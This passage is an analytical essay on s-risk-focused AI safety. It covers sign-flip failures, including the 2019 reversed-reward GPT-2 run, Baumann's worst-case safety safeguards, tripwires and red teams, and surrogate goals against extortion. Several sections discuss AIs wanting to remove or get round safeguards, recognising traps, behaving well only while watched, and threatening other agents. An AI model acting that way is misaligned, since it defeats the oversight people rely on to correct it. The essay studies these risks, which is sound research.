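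The other reader pointed out that an AI with the shared label would not distinguish death from something worse. Suppose it must choose between a plan with a 1% chance of human extinction and a plan with a 0.9% chance of everyone being tortured indefinitely. It would pick the torture plan because 0.9% is the lower probability. It would also refuse to help a dying patient who begged for death, since it could not count any life as worse than dying. The reader added that how much this flaw matters depends on how often such choices come up. Operators could make them instead, as long as they were still in control and had time.

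### A goal that is safe in both directions

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether a goal could be good when an AI maximised it and harmless when an AI minimised it. Tomasik's essay contains one half-joking answer, "positive utilitarianism", which counts happiness but not suffering. An AI that minimised happiness would be satisfied with an empty universe. But an AI that maximised happiness would disregard any suffering it caused and try to fill space with minds, which is how the MisconfiguredMinds scenario begins. For that scenario, Tomasik thought negative utilitarianism was the safest goal because its followers wouldn't try to create happy minds.

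Stuart Armstrong, who devised the utility indifference technique for shutdown buttons, gave a more mathematical answer. He took two excellent outcomes, *B*₁ and *B*₂, and gave *B*₁ a score of 1, *B*₂ a score of −1, and everything else a score of 0. An AI that maximises the score aims for *B*₁ and one that minimises it aims for *B*₂, so people get an excellent world either way.

Armstrong noted that this works only under certain assumptions about which gambles between worlds are possible. Every other future, from a pleasant one to the worst imaginable, scores 0. The AI would therefore prefer a 10% chance of *B*₁ and a 90% chance of disaster, worth 0.1, to a guaranteed merely good future, worth 0.

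His second version avoids this. Let *X* be a trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. Let *U* be a normal utility function with values between 0 and 1, and give the AI the goal *XU*. An AI that maximises *XU* sets the switch to 1 and makes *U* as high as possible. An AI that minimises *XU* sets the switch to −1 and also makes *U* as high as possible, since that gives the lowest product.

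The design's behaviour therefore depends on where zero is on the utility scale. Subtracting a constant from every score makes no difference to an ordinary utility maximiser, but it can be disastrous here. If a bug subtracts 1 from every value of *U*, the best world scores 0 and the worst scores −1. The worst world is now furthest from zero, so the AI sets the switch to −1 and creates it. Any subtraction greater than 0.5 would have this effect, while a smaller one would do no harm.

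Fixing *X* at −1 is equally dangerous, because an AI that correctly maximises *XU* then does best by making *U* zero, which means the worst world. The design also doesn't help if *U* itself ranks worlds in the wrong order, as it might if a programmer swapped the labels for "better" and "worse" while the AI was learning *U*. Armstrong's trick answers Miles's question in theory and protects against a sign flip in the finished goal, but it makes other small errors much more serious.

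### A flipped sign at OpenAI

A sign error of this kind has occurred in the training of a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, which had 774 million parameters, to continue extracts from books in a "positive and happy" way. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations for each extract. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to write text that this model scored highly. A penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2 kept the writing natural.

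While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so GPT-2 kept writing natural language while being trained towards the lowest scores. The labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, and never to choose one even if it was cheerful. GPT-2 soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the extract. The researchers were asleep during the training run and found the problem only after it had finished.

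OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It suggests letting any labeller halt a training run that is going wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

The case supports the worry. Competent people made a sign error, nobody caught it during training, and the model remained fluent. The rule against explicit text also determined what the inverted model produced, which is the backfire that Yudkowsky feared from telling an AI what to avoid. The case also supports the Arbital reader's objection. The labellers only picked the best of four continuations, yet the reward model learned enough from their choices for an inverted GPT-2 to produce what they most wanted to avoid.

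But the fluent result needed two reversals at once, and the researchers expected that flipping the reward would normally produce nonsense. Most sign errors in more complex systems would probably also produce useless results. An AI with a reversed bonus for exploring new strategies, for example, might stop learning. The actual error was also obvious once somebody looked at the output, and the model had no way to hide it or act on it. A sign flip would be more dangerous in a system that kept learning after its release, because it could happen after all the tests, or in an AI capable enough to behave well while people were watching.

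The model was also only minimizing the score from a reward model trained on short continuations of stories, which has little to do with producing the worst possible universe. To become SignFlip, an AI would need an accurate account of human values, the power to act on it and a sign error that survived until it had that power.

Later language models can turn bad without a sign error, as shown by emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in many other areas. One possible explanation is that the model has learned a general contrast between good and bad conduct, so training that shifts it toward bad conduct in one area also shifts it in others. This would make today's models less well separated from their opposites than Yudkowsky wanted. Still, a model that imitates a villain is very different from an agent that works out what people most dread and tries to create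 it.

### Does alignment research make near misses more likely?

Gloor and Baumann disagreed in the comments on Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* about whether alignment work is also the best way to reduce s-risks. Baumann had written that this would be "a striking coincidence". A reader answered that general methods often serve unrelated purposes, and gave the example of Google using the same algorithms for unrelated searches.

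Gloor agreed that if most of the expected harm came from misaligned AI, people worried about s-risks should simply work on the top priorities in alignment. But he thought the worst failures, which arguably account for most of the expected harm, would never arise if nobody tried to align AI. He cited Yudkowsky's principle in support. He mainly feared that alignment would work well in some respects while things as a whole didn't go to plan.

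Baumann argued that a completely misaligned AI might also cause suffering as a side effect or get into conflicts with other AIs, including aligned ones. Some partly aligned designs might be much worse than either a fully aligned or a fully misaligned AI, but others might be more benign. He did not find it obvious that alignment work made the dangerous designs more likely. Even if it did, people already do alignment research, and *more* of it might still make near misses less likely.

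Tomasik compared the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve in economics, in which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. With no alignment research, an AI's goal has nothing to do with human values and cannot come close to matching them. With perfect research, there are no misses. The risk is highest somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows which side of the peak humanity is on, so additional research could raise or lower the risk.

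A simple model shows how this could happen. Let *x* be the chance that developers point an AI at human values, and *y* the chance that they get the details right if they do. The chance of a near miss is *x*(1 − *y*). The figures below are invented.

| Alignment research | Aimed at human values (*x*) | Details right if so (*y*) | Chance of a near miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | – | 0% |
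| Some | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| More | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Much more | 90% | 80% | 18% |

Every row with research has a higher chance of a near miss than the row without, as Gloor feared. But going from "more" research to "much more" nearly halves the risk, as Baumann suggested it might. Someone deciding whether to fund another year of research needs to know the effect of that year, which a comparison with a world without any research doesn't show.

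In this model, the *kind* of research also matters more than the amount. Research that only helps developers aim an AI at human values raises *x*, which always increases the risk, while research that gets the details right raises *y*, which always reduces it. Raising *x* by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to the risk in the "some" row and 0.5 in the "more" row. Raising *y* by one point removes 0.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. This fits Gloor's 2016 advice to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first. Tomasik likewise thought that work on avoiding near misses, including Yudkowsky's principle, was a better use of effort than trying to increase or decrease the total amount of alignment research.

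Gloor's comparison with a world that never tried to align AI has also become less relevant. Today's language models learn a great deal about human values before any alignment work begins, so *x* may be well above zero even without that work. Baumann's post adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to work on alignment, because an AI that doesn't reliably do what its users want is not much use.

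In his comment, Gloor listed the research he was most happy to see more of. One item was using AI to carry out "pivotal acts", single actions that greatly improve humanity's position, before giving the AI a full specification of human values. This is close to Yudkowsky's limited-task AI. In the model's terms, it means deliberately keeping *x* low until *y* is high.

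## Baumann's programme of worst-case AI safety

Gloor and Baumann argued about near misses under a post meant to turn the scattered fail-safe ideas into a field of research. Tobias Baumann wrote two posts about this field for a personal website on s-risks. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* (2017) lists technical ideas, and *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018) defines the field and argues that more people should work in it. Baumann claimed credit only for collecting the ideas and relating them to s-risks, and warned that many, perhaps all, of them might be infeasible.

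### What the programme covers

Alignment researchers ask how to design powerful agents that reliably pursue human values. Baumann asked how to design them so that they reliably avoid s-risks, and named two requirements:

- An advanced AI does not create large amounts of suffering as a means to some other end.
- Conflicts between AIs, or between AIs and people, do not escalate into very bad outcomes. Other agents should have nothing to gain by creating something terrible in order to extort the AI, and the AI should not make illegitimate threats of its own, or at least should not carry them out.

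Baumann thought that, at first sight, protecting an AI from threats and stopping it from making them were about equally important. Every threat has a maker and a target, so in a population of similar AIs the average one makes as many threats as it receives. A careful developer's AI is probably not average, though. It would seldom threaten anyone, but it would care about people, which gives others something to threaten.

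The two requirements don't cover an AI whose goal is suffering itself. Tomasik's SignFlip creates misery without using it as a means to anything else or threatening anyone, and a spiteful AI may do the same on a smaller scale. Baumann's general question covers these cases, but developers could fully meet both requirements and still face the risk of a sign error.

Baumann used "worst-case AI safety" only for technical measures. He was unsure whether these were worth more than moral advocacy, AI policy or international cooperation to prevent arms races. Alignment researchers also use "worst-case" in another sense. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* discusses when researchers should assume that things will go as badly as possible. Making this assumption is a way to make a safety method robust, and it requires no particular concern about suffering.

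Worst-case AI safety overlaps with fail-safe measures, and a backup goal that prevents vast suffering is an example of both. Baumann's example of a measure that belongs only to worst-case safety is giving an aligned AI a surrogate goal, which acts as a decoy for threats. Nothing has failed in that case, because the AI does what its owners want, but other agents might still threaten what the owners value. A measure that kept humans alive after a failed alignment attempt would be fail-safe in Baumann's sense, even if it did nothing about suffering in the AI's simulations.

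### Many unreliable safeguards

Engineers make critical systems reliable through redundancy, such as backup generators, and through features that limit the damage from a particular failure, such as sprinklers. Baumann suggested giving an AI many safeguards, in the hope that at least one would work even if each was unreliable. He doubted this was a good way to align an AI with human values, but thought it more promising when the aim was only to prevent the worst failures.

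As with a backup goal and its test, the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. The table below uses invented numbers. Each safeguard fails half the time against an ordinary AI, and the last column adds a 10% chance that the AI is clever enough to defeat all of them.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with a 10% chance of a very capable AI |
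| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 21% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

Going from five safeguards to ten helps a lot in the middle column and very little in the last one. The scenarios that worried Baumann mostly involve very capable AIs.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Baumann expected no strong trade-offs between worst-case measures and alignment, because people will design artificial agents from scratch. But Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that a developer has to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints. A change meant to improve one of them, such as safety, affects others in ways nobody anticipated. A safeguard trained into the model therefore competes with the model's other requirements. A separate program that monitors the model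 avoids most of this interference.

### Can a penalty for suffering be strong enough?

Baumann's list of safeguards includes a "never cause suffering" component in the AI's reward function, strong enough that no other goal can override it. He added in a footnote that if the other goals are unbounded, the component would have to be infinitely strong to work reliably.

Suppose an AI scores one point per paperclip and loses a million points per unit of suffering. It could run simulations that cause 10¹² units of suffering, losing 10¹⁸ points, and learn from them how to make 0.1% more paperclips. If it has enough material for 10²⁰ paperclips, the knowledge is worth 10¹⁷ points, so it doesn't run the simulations. If it has enough for 10³⁰, the knowledge is worth 10²⁷ points, so it does. Making the penalty a million times heavier raises the loss to only 10²⁴ points, so the AI still runs them. Any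 finite penalty fails once the AI has enough material, because the suffering happens once and the benefit grows with the amount of material.

The result is different if suffering grows with production. If worker programs cause one unit of suffering for every thousand paperclips they make, the AI loses a million points for every thousand it gains, so it won't use them at any scale. A finite penalty can therefore prevent this suffering, provided the AI doesn't find workers that make far more paperclips per unit of suffering.

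An infinite penalty would instead stop the main goal from ever affecting the AI's choices, because almost everything an AI could do carries some tiny chance of causing suffering. The AI would do whatever made that chance smallest, which might mean doing nothing.

Baumann thought the approach was more promising if the AI's other goals were bounded. If the main goal can never score more than 1 and vast suffering subtracts 2 points, no gain on that goal can make up for causing it. Even Gloor's paperclip protector would behave better, because the extra tenth of a percentage point of safety it sought by running enormous simulations would be worth only 0.001 points. The penalty works less well against plans that only risk vast suffering. A plan with a 1% chance of causing it loses 0.02 points in expectation, so the AI would accept the risk if the plan improved its main score by 0.03.

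His other suggestion was a "moral parliament", in which different goals have votes and the anti-suffering faction holds a significant share, perhaps a majority. The number of votes doesn't grow with the size of the universe, so the prospect of more paperclips can't outweigh the anti-suffering faction.

### When the AI wants the safeguards gone

The incentive to remove constraints, which backup goals were partly meant to avoid, affects Baumann's other safeguards too. Developers can count on the AI failing to remove them, but he thought they should first try to give it no reason to, though he knew of no rigorous way to do that. The penalty does best by this standard because, like the backup clause, it is part of the goal that the AI protects. A separate detector that shuts the AI down, or a rule that it must ask people before creating sentient beings, gets in the way of that goal, so the AI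 has a reason to get round it.

Even a safeguard that stays in place may only divert the AI from a harmful plan to the one it ranks next, which is often nearly the same. Safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 100 to a plan that simulates suffering animals, 99 to the same plan with slightly simpler animals, and 80 to a plan with no animals. If a rule blocks only the first plan, the AI will choose the second, which may be just as cruel.

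Baumann answered that this matters less if the aim is only to prevent the worst outcomes. Blocking bad plans one at a time is a hopeless way to reach the single outcome people want. But for worst-case safety, the plan that replaces a blocked one only has to involve much less suffering, and he hoped it usually would.

That answer is reasonable for an AI that doesn't care about suffering. Most of what such an AI could do involves no suffering, so a rule that covers the cruel plan and its close variants will probably push it towards something harmless. The answer doesn't work for SignFlip, which, if banned from making the worst possible world, would make the second worst. It works much better for Baumann's first requirement, on instrumental suffering, than for near misses.

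### Bait and hostile reviewers

Tripwires were already a familiar idea. Baumann proposed baiting them to test whether an AI would cause vast suffering as a side effect or gain power through extortion, the behaviours most likely to lead to s-risks. He called the approach "rather flaky" because a superintelligent AI might recognise any trap that people could design.

An AI that leaves the bait alone either is safe or has noticed the trap. Suppose developers think there is a 30% chance that their AI is unsafe. If an unsafe AI would recognise the trap 20% of the time, passing the test lowers the 30% to about 8%. If it would recognise the trap 80% of the time, passing lowers the 30% only to about 26%. The test therefore becomes less informative as AIs improve, and developers may not know by how much.

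Baumann also drew on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion of using "red teams" to make AI systems more robust. A highly capable AI would search for situations in which a new AI might cause an s-risk. Developers would use any it found in the next round of training, and finding none would be some evidence of safety. The search would target rare failures that ordinary testing finds only by chance. Baumann noted that it works best when the searching AI is more capable than the AI under test, which is a problem when testing the world's most capable AI, the one that most needs checking.

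The list also extends a scheme in which one group of AIs, Team A, tries to convince a human judge that a plan is good, while Team B tries to convince the judge that it is flawed. Baumann wanted to add a Team C to argue that carrying out the plan would be an s-risk. The extra team makes sense because Team B will use whichever objection is most persuasive. If a plan has a 30% chance of losing money and a 0.1% chance of causing vast suffering, Team B will probably talk about the money. But Team C has to find an s-risk in every plan, even the harmless ones, so the judge would hear many far-fetched warnings and might stop listening.

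### Detecting suffering

Several of these measures work only if a machine can recognise suffering. Baumann wanted a technical definition to replace philosophical ones such as "a conscious experience of subjectively negative valence". He pointed to a paper by Caspar Oesterheld on formalising preference utilitarianism as an example of making a philosophical concept precise. In the meantime, researchers could study how well machine learning systems detect suffering in pictures and text. A team at Cambridge had recently built a system that assessed pain in sheep.

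Sheep are a much easier case than the minds in Gloor's scenarios. People already have good evidence about which sheep are in pain, so they can label examples and check the system's answers. Nobody can label which worker programs suffer. A detector trained on animals would also rely on outward signs that a program running a factory has no reason to show.

Baumann also thought formal descriptions of dangerous behaviour would help, especially one that distinguished extortion from mutually beneficial trade. He acknowledged that no rigorous definition existed. One obvious test is whether the target would have been better off if the other party had never appeared. This test correctly classifies a kidnapper's demand as extortion, but it does the same to a competitor who opens a shop across the road and offers to leave for a fee. Baumann's ban on *illegitimate* threats depends on settling cases like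 this.

A reader of the copy of *Focus areas* on the institute's blog suggested a simpler measure, a "right-to-exit". The reader thought that the AI safety community would have only marginal influence on how AI develops and that concentrated effort and simple changes were most likely to have any effect, so people should agree on the simplest measure that a large coalition could support. The reply asked what exactly a "right-to-exit" meant, but presumably it would let a mind end its existence if that became unbearable.

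Such a right would avoid the problem of detecting suffering, because the sufferers themselves would detect it. The reader conceded that it would also select for agents that gave too little weight to suffering. The right would do nothing for minds too simple to use it, and an extortionist would have no reason to grant it.

### A striking coincidence?

Baumann allowed that aligned AI might make s-risks less likely, but he thought it would be "a striking coincidence" if the best work on alignment were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. The reader who replied with the comparison to Google's search algorithms added that a method for sorting numbers will also sort words.

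Gloor granted that an overlap between worst-case AI safety and alignment work would not be so striking a coincidence, though he thought complete overlap very unlikely. Baumann granted that alignment is general-purpose and wrote that, with some caveats, the two fields would be identical if people aligned an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks. In practice, he wrote, people will align AIs with "human values" or some economic goal. He added that the remaining problem might then not be a technical one.

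The reader's search engine analogy supports that last concession, because a search engine only looks for what somebody types into it. If alignment gives developers a reliable way to install goals, someone still has to ask for an AI that avoids causing suffering, and getting them to ask takes persuasion rather than tripwires.

The analogy is less convincing for conflicts. An AI that does what decent people want can still face an extortionist, and its owners may not know how it should respond. Competition might also force it to decide before they could work that out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* takes much the same position as Baumann, that solving alignment appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

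Gloor's priorities had moved in this direction. He wrote in the same comment that most of the ideas in his 2016 report now seemed inapplicable to him and "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising alignment approaches. He disliked many of the ideas in *Focus areas* for similar reasons. Besides pivotal acts, he now favoured research on bargaining, on threats and the decision theory behind them, and on surrogate goals. He thought these much more likely to reduce s-risks than other alignment-related topics. His change of mind seriously weakens the case for the list of safeguards, which his report inspired, but strengthens the case for Baumann's second requirement.

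### Is a narrower problem easier?

Baumann argued for worst-case AI safety in terms of importance, tractability and neglectedness, the criteria effective altruists often use to compare problems. On importance, he thought the choice between alignment and worst-case safety was mainly a moral one. People who put preventing severe suffering first would choose worst-case safety, and people who put great value on utopia would tend to choose alignment. But even someone who cared only about suffering should work on alignment if that reduced s-risks more, and whether it does is an empirical question.

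Baumann wrote that worst-case safety is plausibly "somewhat more tractable" than alignment, partly because human values may be complicated, as Sotala and Gloor had argued. He allowed that the difference might be small, since the main difficulty could be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behaviour. He also expected advanced AI to arrive gradually and involve many actors, which made him more pessimistic about influencing the distant future. He argued that this applied equally to alignment, so worst-case safety was still at least as tractable.

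Shah, who in 2018 was writing the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, doubted that a narrower problem had to be easier. It seemed easier to him to align an AI with people, or keep it under human control, than to think of every way vast suffering could happen and prevent each one separately. He compared this to mathematics, where a stronger statement is often easier to prove. For example, it's hard to prove directly that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always a perfect square, because knowing only that 1 + 3 + 5 is a square isn't enough to show that adding 7 gives another. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly *n*² is easy to prove one step at a time, because *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)².

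In *My research methodology*, Christiano defends a demanding target for a different reason. He looks for training methods about which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. He admits that this is a much higher bar and may be impossible to meet, but he thinks the work could be easier in some ways. This is partly because researchers can iterate much faster when one plausible story is enough to reject a method, without waiting for an experiment.

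Shah's objection applies fully to safeguards that each deal with one danger, such as a tripwire for extortion. It applies less to measures that cover many dangers at once. If an AI has to ask for approval before creating any sentient being, developers don't need to foresee every reason it might have for creating one. Only if alignment works does it cover even more dangers without developers having to foresee each one.

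Baumann also claims too hastily that worst-case safety is "at least as tractable" as alignment. The obstacles the two share don't put worst-case safety ahead, and it has the further problem of lacking feedback. Developers learn every day whether their models do what users want, but they will probably never see a small s-risk, so they can't tell whether a measure against it has worked. The programme avoids this problem only in the parts that have an ordinary, small-scale counterpart, such as whether a model makes threats in a negotiation.

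### Has it stayed neglected?

Baumann wrote that worst-case AI safety was "about as neglected as it gets". In his view, a cause that would soon attract plenty of money wasn't neglected, even if few people were working on it yet. He expected alignment to attract many more people once the problem became obvious, and companies to pay for it out of self-interest. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would have a commercial reason to take precautions against s-risks, or that such work would ever become mainstream. He called this bad news, but said it meant each additional person could make a bigger difference.

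If every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, one more person in a field of 10 adds about 95 times as much progress as one more in a field of 1,000. Worst-case safety could then be the better choice for the next researcher even if it were otherwise much less promising than alignment. That assumption is doubtful for the parts of the programme that need a definition of suffering, where the first ten people might make no progress.

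The forecast about alignment has clearly come true. Large AI companies now have alignment departments, including the one that Shah runs. The forecast about s-risks has mostly held. The argument in *The case for suffering focused AI governance*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann later co-founded, rests on misuse, conflict, harmful institutions and concentrated power. These are subjects for the non-technical work that Baumann had kept separate from worst-case AI safety.

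Baumann was less accurate about methods. AI companies now routinely red-team their models and use separate programs to watch them for dangerous behaviour, because they have commercial reasons to prevent other kinds of harm. Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs and Redwood's for spillway motivations are fail-safe measures by Baumann's definition, but their main purpose is to prevent AI takeovers. None of the experiments on these ideas measured anything about suffering.

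## Surrogate goals that draw threats away from what matters

Gloor lost confidence in most of the fail-safe measures but stayed interested in surrogate goals, which belong to the half of Baumann's programme that deals with threats. If an AI that cares about people refuses the demands of an extortionist, who then torments simulated minds as threatened, vast suffering could follow even though neither side wanted it for its own sake.

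A surrogate goal is an otherwise meaningless goal that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent cares about. Baumann published the idea on a personal website in December 2017, and the institute's blog posted it in February 2018. He credited a conversation with Oesterheld, who had proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

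### Alice, Bob and the platinum sphere

The example that Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, works through has two characters. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her utility function *U* so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Her new function is

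*U*′ = *U* + *V*

where *V* is a large negative number if such a sphere exists and zero otherwise. If *V* has enough weight, Bob can get as much out of Alice by threatening to make the sphere as by threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the world contains an odd lump of platinum and Alice is still alive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice loses 20 if she gives in to Bob's death threat and 100 if he carries it out. She gives in nine times out of ten. The tenth time she refuses, and Bob does what he threatened.

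| | Bob threatens her life | Bob threatens to make the sphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from giving in | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 18 |
| Loss from carried-out threats, by her original values | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0 |
| Expected loss per threat, by her original values | 28 | 18 |
| Expected loss per threat, by her new values | 28 | 28 |

The last row shows why Alice still responds to threats exactly as before. Under her new values, the sphere is as bad as death, so she has no reason to become more stubborn, and Bob has no reason to object to the change.

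Alice still loses 18, because the surrogate goal doesn't reduce what she pays. It also doesn't stop a malicious agent from using the money to gain power. Baumann presented it as a partial remedy that people could combine with any other measure against extortion. It could backfire if it attracted more threats, and with these numbers Alice is worse off once threats become about 56% more common. For someone who cares only about the harm from carried-out threats, that harm disappears, and the money matters mainly because of what Bob might do with it.

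Baumann doubted that people could give themselves surrogate goals, though he thought a whole society might manage to instil an arbitrary goal in its next generation. He also wondered whether the anger people feel when somebody burns a flag works a little like a surrogate goal. Adopting such goals seemed more realistic for AI systems. If an AI manages someone's money and has learned that person's preferences, including what they dread most, another AI could use that information against it.

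### What the sphere has to get right

Baumann chose a platinum sphere of a kind that almost never occurs by chance, so that Alice would not spend her time stopping people from making them. He suggested specifying a temperature or an irregular shape to make it even rarer. He preferred a dormant version of the goal, in which Alice minds the sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat, so she has no reason to interfere with a jeweller who happens to make one. But this version needs a reliable way to tell a threat from an offer of trade, which Baumann considered a hard problem in its own right.

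The surrogate also has to draw threats away from the original goal, and it fails to do this if Bob can threaten both at once. "Prevent murder" would be a useless surrogate because a threat to kill Alice also threatens that goal. Even with an unrelated surrogate, Bob might threaten both Alice's life and the sphere to maximize the pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggested making the sphere's badness grow without limit as its size increases. Bob could then increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening Alice's life.

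The surrogate goal protects Alice only if Bob believes she has it, because he chooses his target based on what he thinks she cares about. If she has adopted the goal but he thinks it is a ruse, he threatens her life, and she is no worse off than before. If she only pretends to have adopted it, he may see through her. Once she has adopted it, she also has a reason to keep quiet about it, since she now dreads threats involving platinum, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. Baumann hoped that credibility would be less of a problem for advanced AIs, which might run faithful simulations of each other or have the surrogate goal from the start.

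Baumann's 2018 follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that making a surrogate goal credible conflicts with leaving Alice's other goals alone. People learn what others value mostly by watching what they do. Alice shows that she values her life every time she looks before crossing a road, but a good surrogate goal never affects her everyday behaviour, so it leaves no such evidence. She could prove her sincerity by spending money on preventing spheres, but that would waste what she was trying to protect. Baumann again proposes building AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect.

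Baumann also wanted a surrogate goal to leave threats about as attractive as before, a property he called threatener-neutrality. If the sphere is easier to threaten than Alice's life, perhaps because death threats are illegal and threats against platinum are not, she will face more extortion. If it is harder to threaten, Bob is worse off and may want to punish her for adopting the surrogate. He would have to direct the punishment at her original goal, since only that could deter her while she was still deciding. Unlike a vow never to give in, a threatener-neutral surrogate goal leaves the threatener about as well off as before. Baumann suggested adopting the surrogate before any tougher measures, so that it would deflect punishment for them.

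Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. Better mining could make the sphere cheap to produce, and a shortage of platinum could make it impossible to produce. Baumann proposed a function that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to attack as the original goal. He did not specify the function, and hoped that future AIs would work out the details or that small errors would not matter much.

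Surrogate goals raise more difficulties when many agents adopt them. A threat to Alice's life also puts pressure on her relatives. If each of them picks a different surrogate, a threat to make Alice's sphere frightens only Alice, so Bob may go back to death threats to put pressure on the whole family. If everyone picks the same surrogate, people who never cared about Alice may end up giving something up to protect her. Baumann concluded that surrogates should relate to each other as the original goals do, so that agents with similar goals get similar surrogates. Agents would have to agree on this arrangement, although some might gain by choosing a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats, or a common one whose powerful owners could ban threats altogether.

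Baumann also sketched a more ambitious version, in which Alice adopts the goal of preventing something that is wonderful by her original values. Bob would then improve the world by those values if he carried out his threat. Baumann called this variant particularly brittle. The new goal would have to be dormant, or Alice would spend her time working against what she used to want.

### Would an AI keep a goal like this?

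Yudkowsky had independently considered a similar decoy while thinking about how to keep AI designs far from the worst outcomes. The AI would maximize *U* = *V* + *W*, where *V* now stands for human values. According to *W*, the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless string of characters to be written on a piece of paper. If an error reversed the sign of *U*, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to produce the paper rather than to harm what humans value.

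He rejected this because *U* is not reflectively consistent, which means that an agent with this goal would not choose to keep it. The AI would realise that nobody would ever write the string if *W* did not exist, so the easiest way to prevent the string from being written is to build a successor without *W*. Yudkowsky suggested a patch, in which *W* refers to something that people don't otherwise care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting *W* would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep *W*. The weight on *W* would have to be small enough that the AI made only a modest effort to prevent the event and did not neglect everything else.

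Baumann accepted that Alice might want to drop the sphere or replace it with another surrogate. He proposed that she commit to the new values, for instance by making it a goal in itself to keep them. He admitted that it was unclear how to do this, since an AI that can never change its goals may be unable to fix a mistake in them, but he did not think this problem was insurmountable.

Judging by the earlier numbers, replacement seems a bigger temptation than deletion. If Alice deletes *V* after adopting it, Bob goes back to threatening her life, and she still expects to lose 28 by her new values, so she gains nothing. If she keeps caring about the sphere but adopts a second surrogate that draws the threats, her expected loss falls to 18. That would do no harm by her original values either if the second surrogate works as well as the first, though Bob may lose track of what she cares about.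 Yudkowsky's version is more vulnerable to deletion because *W* ranks as the worst possible event, so an AI that deletes it faces a less terrible threat instead.

Baumann's other reply relied on updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory chooses the best overall policy for all the situations it might face and sticks to it, instead of choosing the best action at each moment. If the best policy for an agent with goal *U* is to treat threats about spheres as seriously as death threats, the agent does that. It never rewrites its goals, so it has no surrogate goal to delete. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts a resolution to follow such a theory as itself a commitment, and Bob would still need to see that Alice had made it.

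### What Bob knows and Alice doesn't

In the simplest case, Alice only has to make the sphere slightly more attractive to threaten than her life. Two short papers from December 2019 examine cases where the parties know less.

In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) assumes that only Bob knows how he would fare after carrying out each threat, including the effects on his reputation. Call his payoff *θ*ₛ if he makes the sphere and *θ*ₒ if he kills Alice. He threatens the sphere only when *θ*ₛ is higher. If *p* is the chance that he carries out a threat and *T* is the harm that Alice would suffer from it, the surrogate saves her

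*p* × *T* × P(*θ*ₛ > *θ*ₒ)

on average. But a threat that is cheaper to carry out also puts Bob in a stronger position to bargain. Using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for how two parties divide a gain, Baumann put Alice's extra loss at *α*(*θ*ₛ − *θ*ₒ)/2 whenever Bob prefers the sphere, where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how credible the threat is.

Baumann then let both payoffs follow bell curves with a spread of 1 and varied how much more attractive the sphere is on average. The table applies his formulas to invented values of *p* = 0.1, *T* = 100 and *α* = 1.

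| Average extra appeal of the sphere | Chance that Bob threatens the sphere | Alice's saving | Alice's bargaining loss | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 7.6 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 9.2 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 9.8 | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Alice should make the sphere noticeably more attractive than her life, and accept that Bob will still threaten her life now and then. If the threatened harm is small, with *T* at 5 instead of 100, every row shows a net loss. She could still gain a tiny amount from a sphere that Bob hardly ever prefers. Baumann concluded that there may be a trade-off, and that surrogate goals are still plausibly worth having when the threatened harm is very large. Those are the cases that people worried about s-risks care about most.

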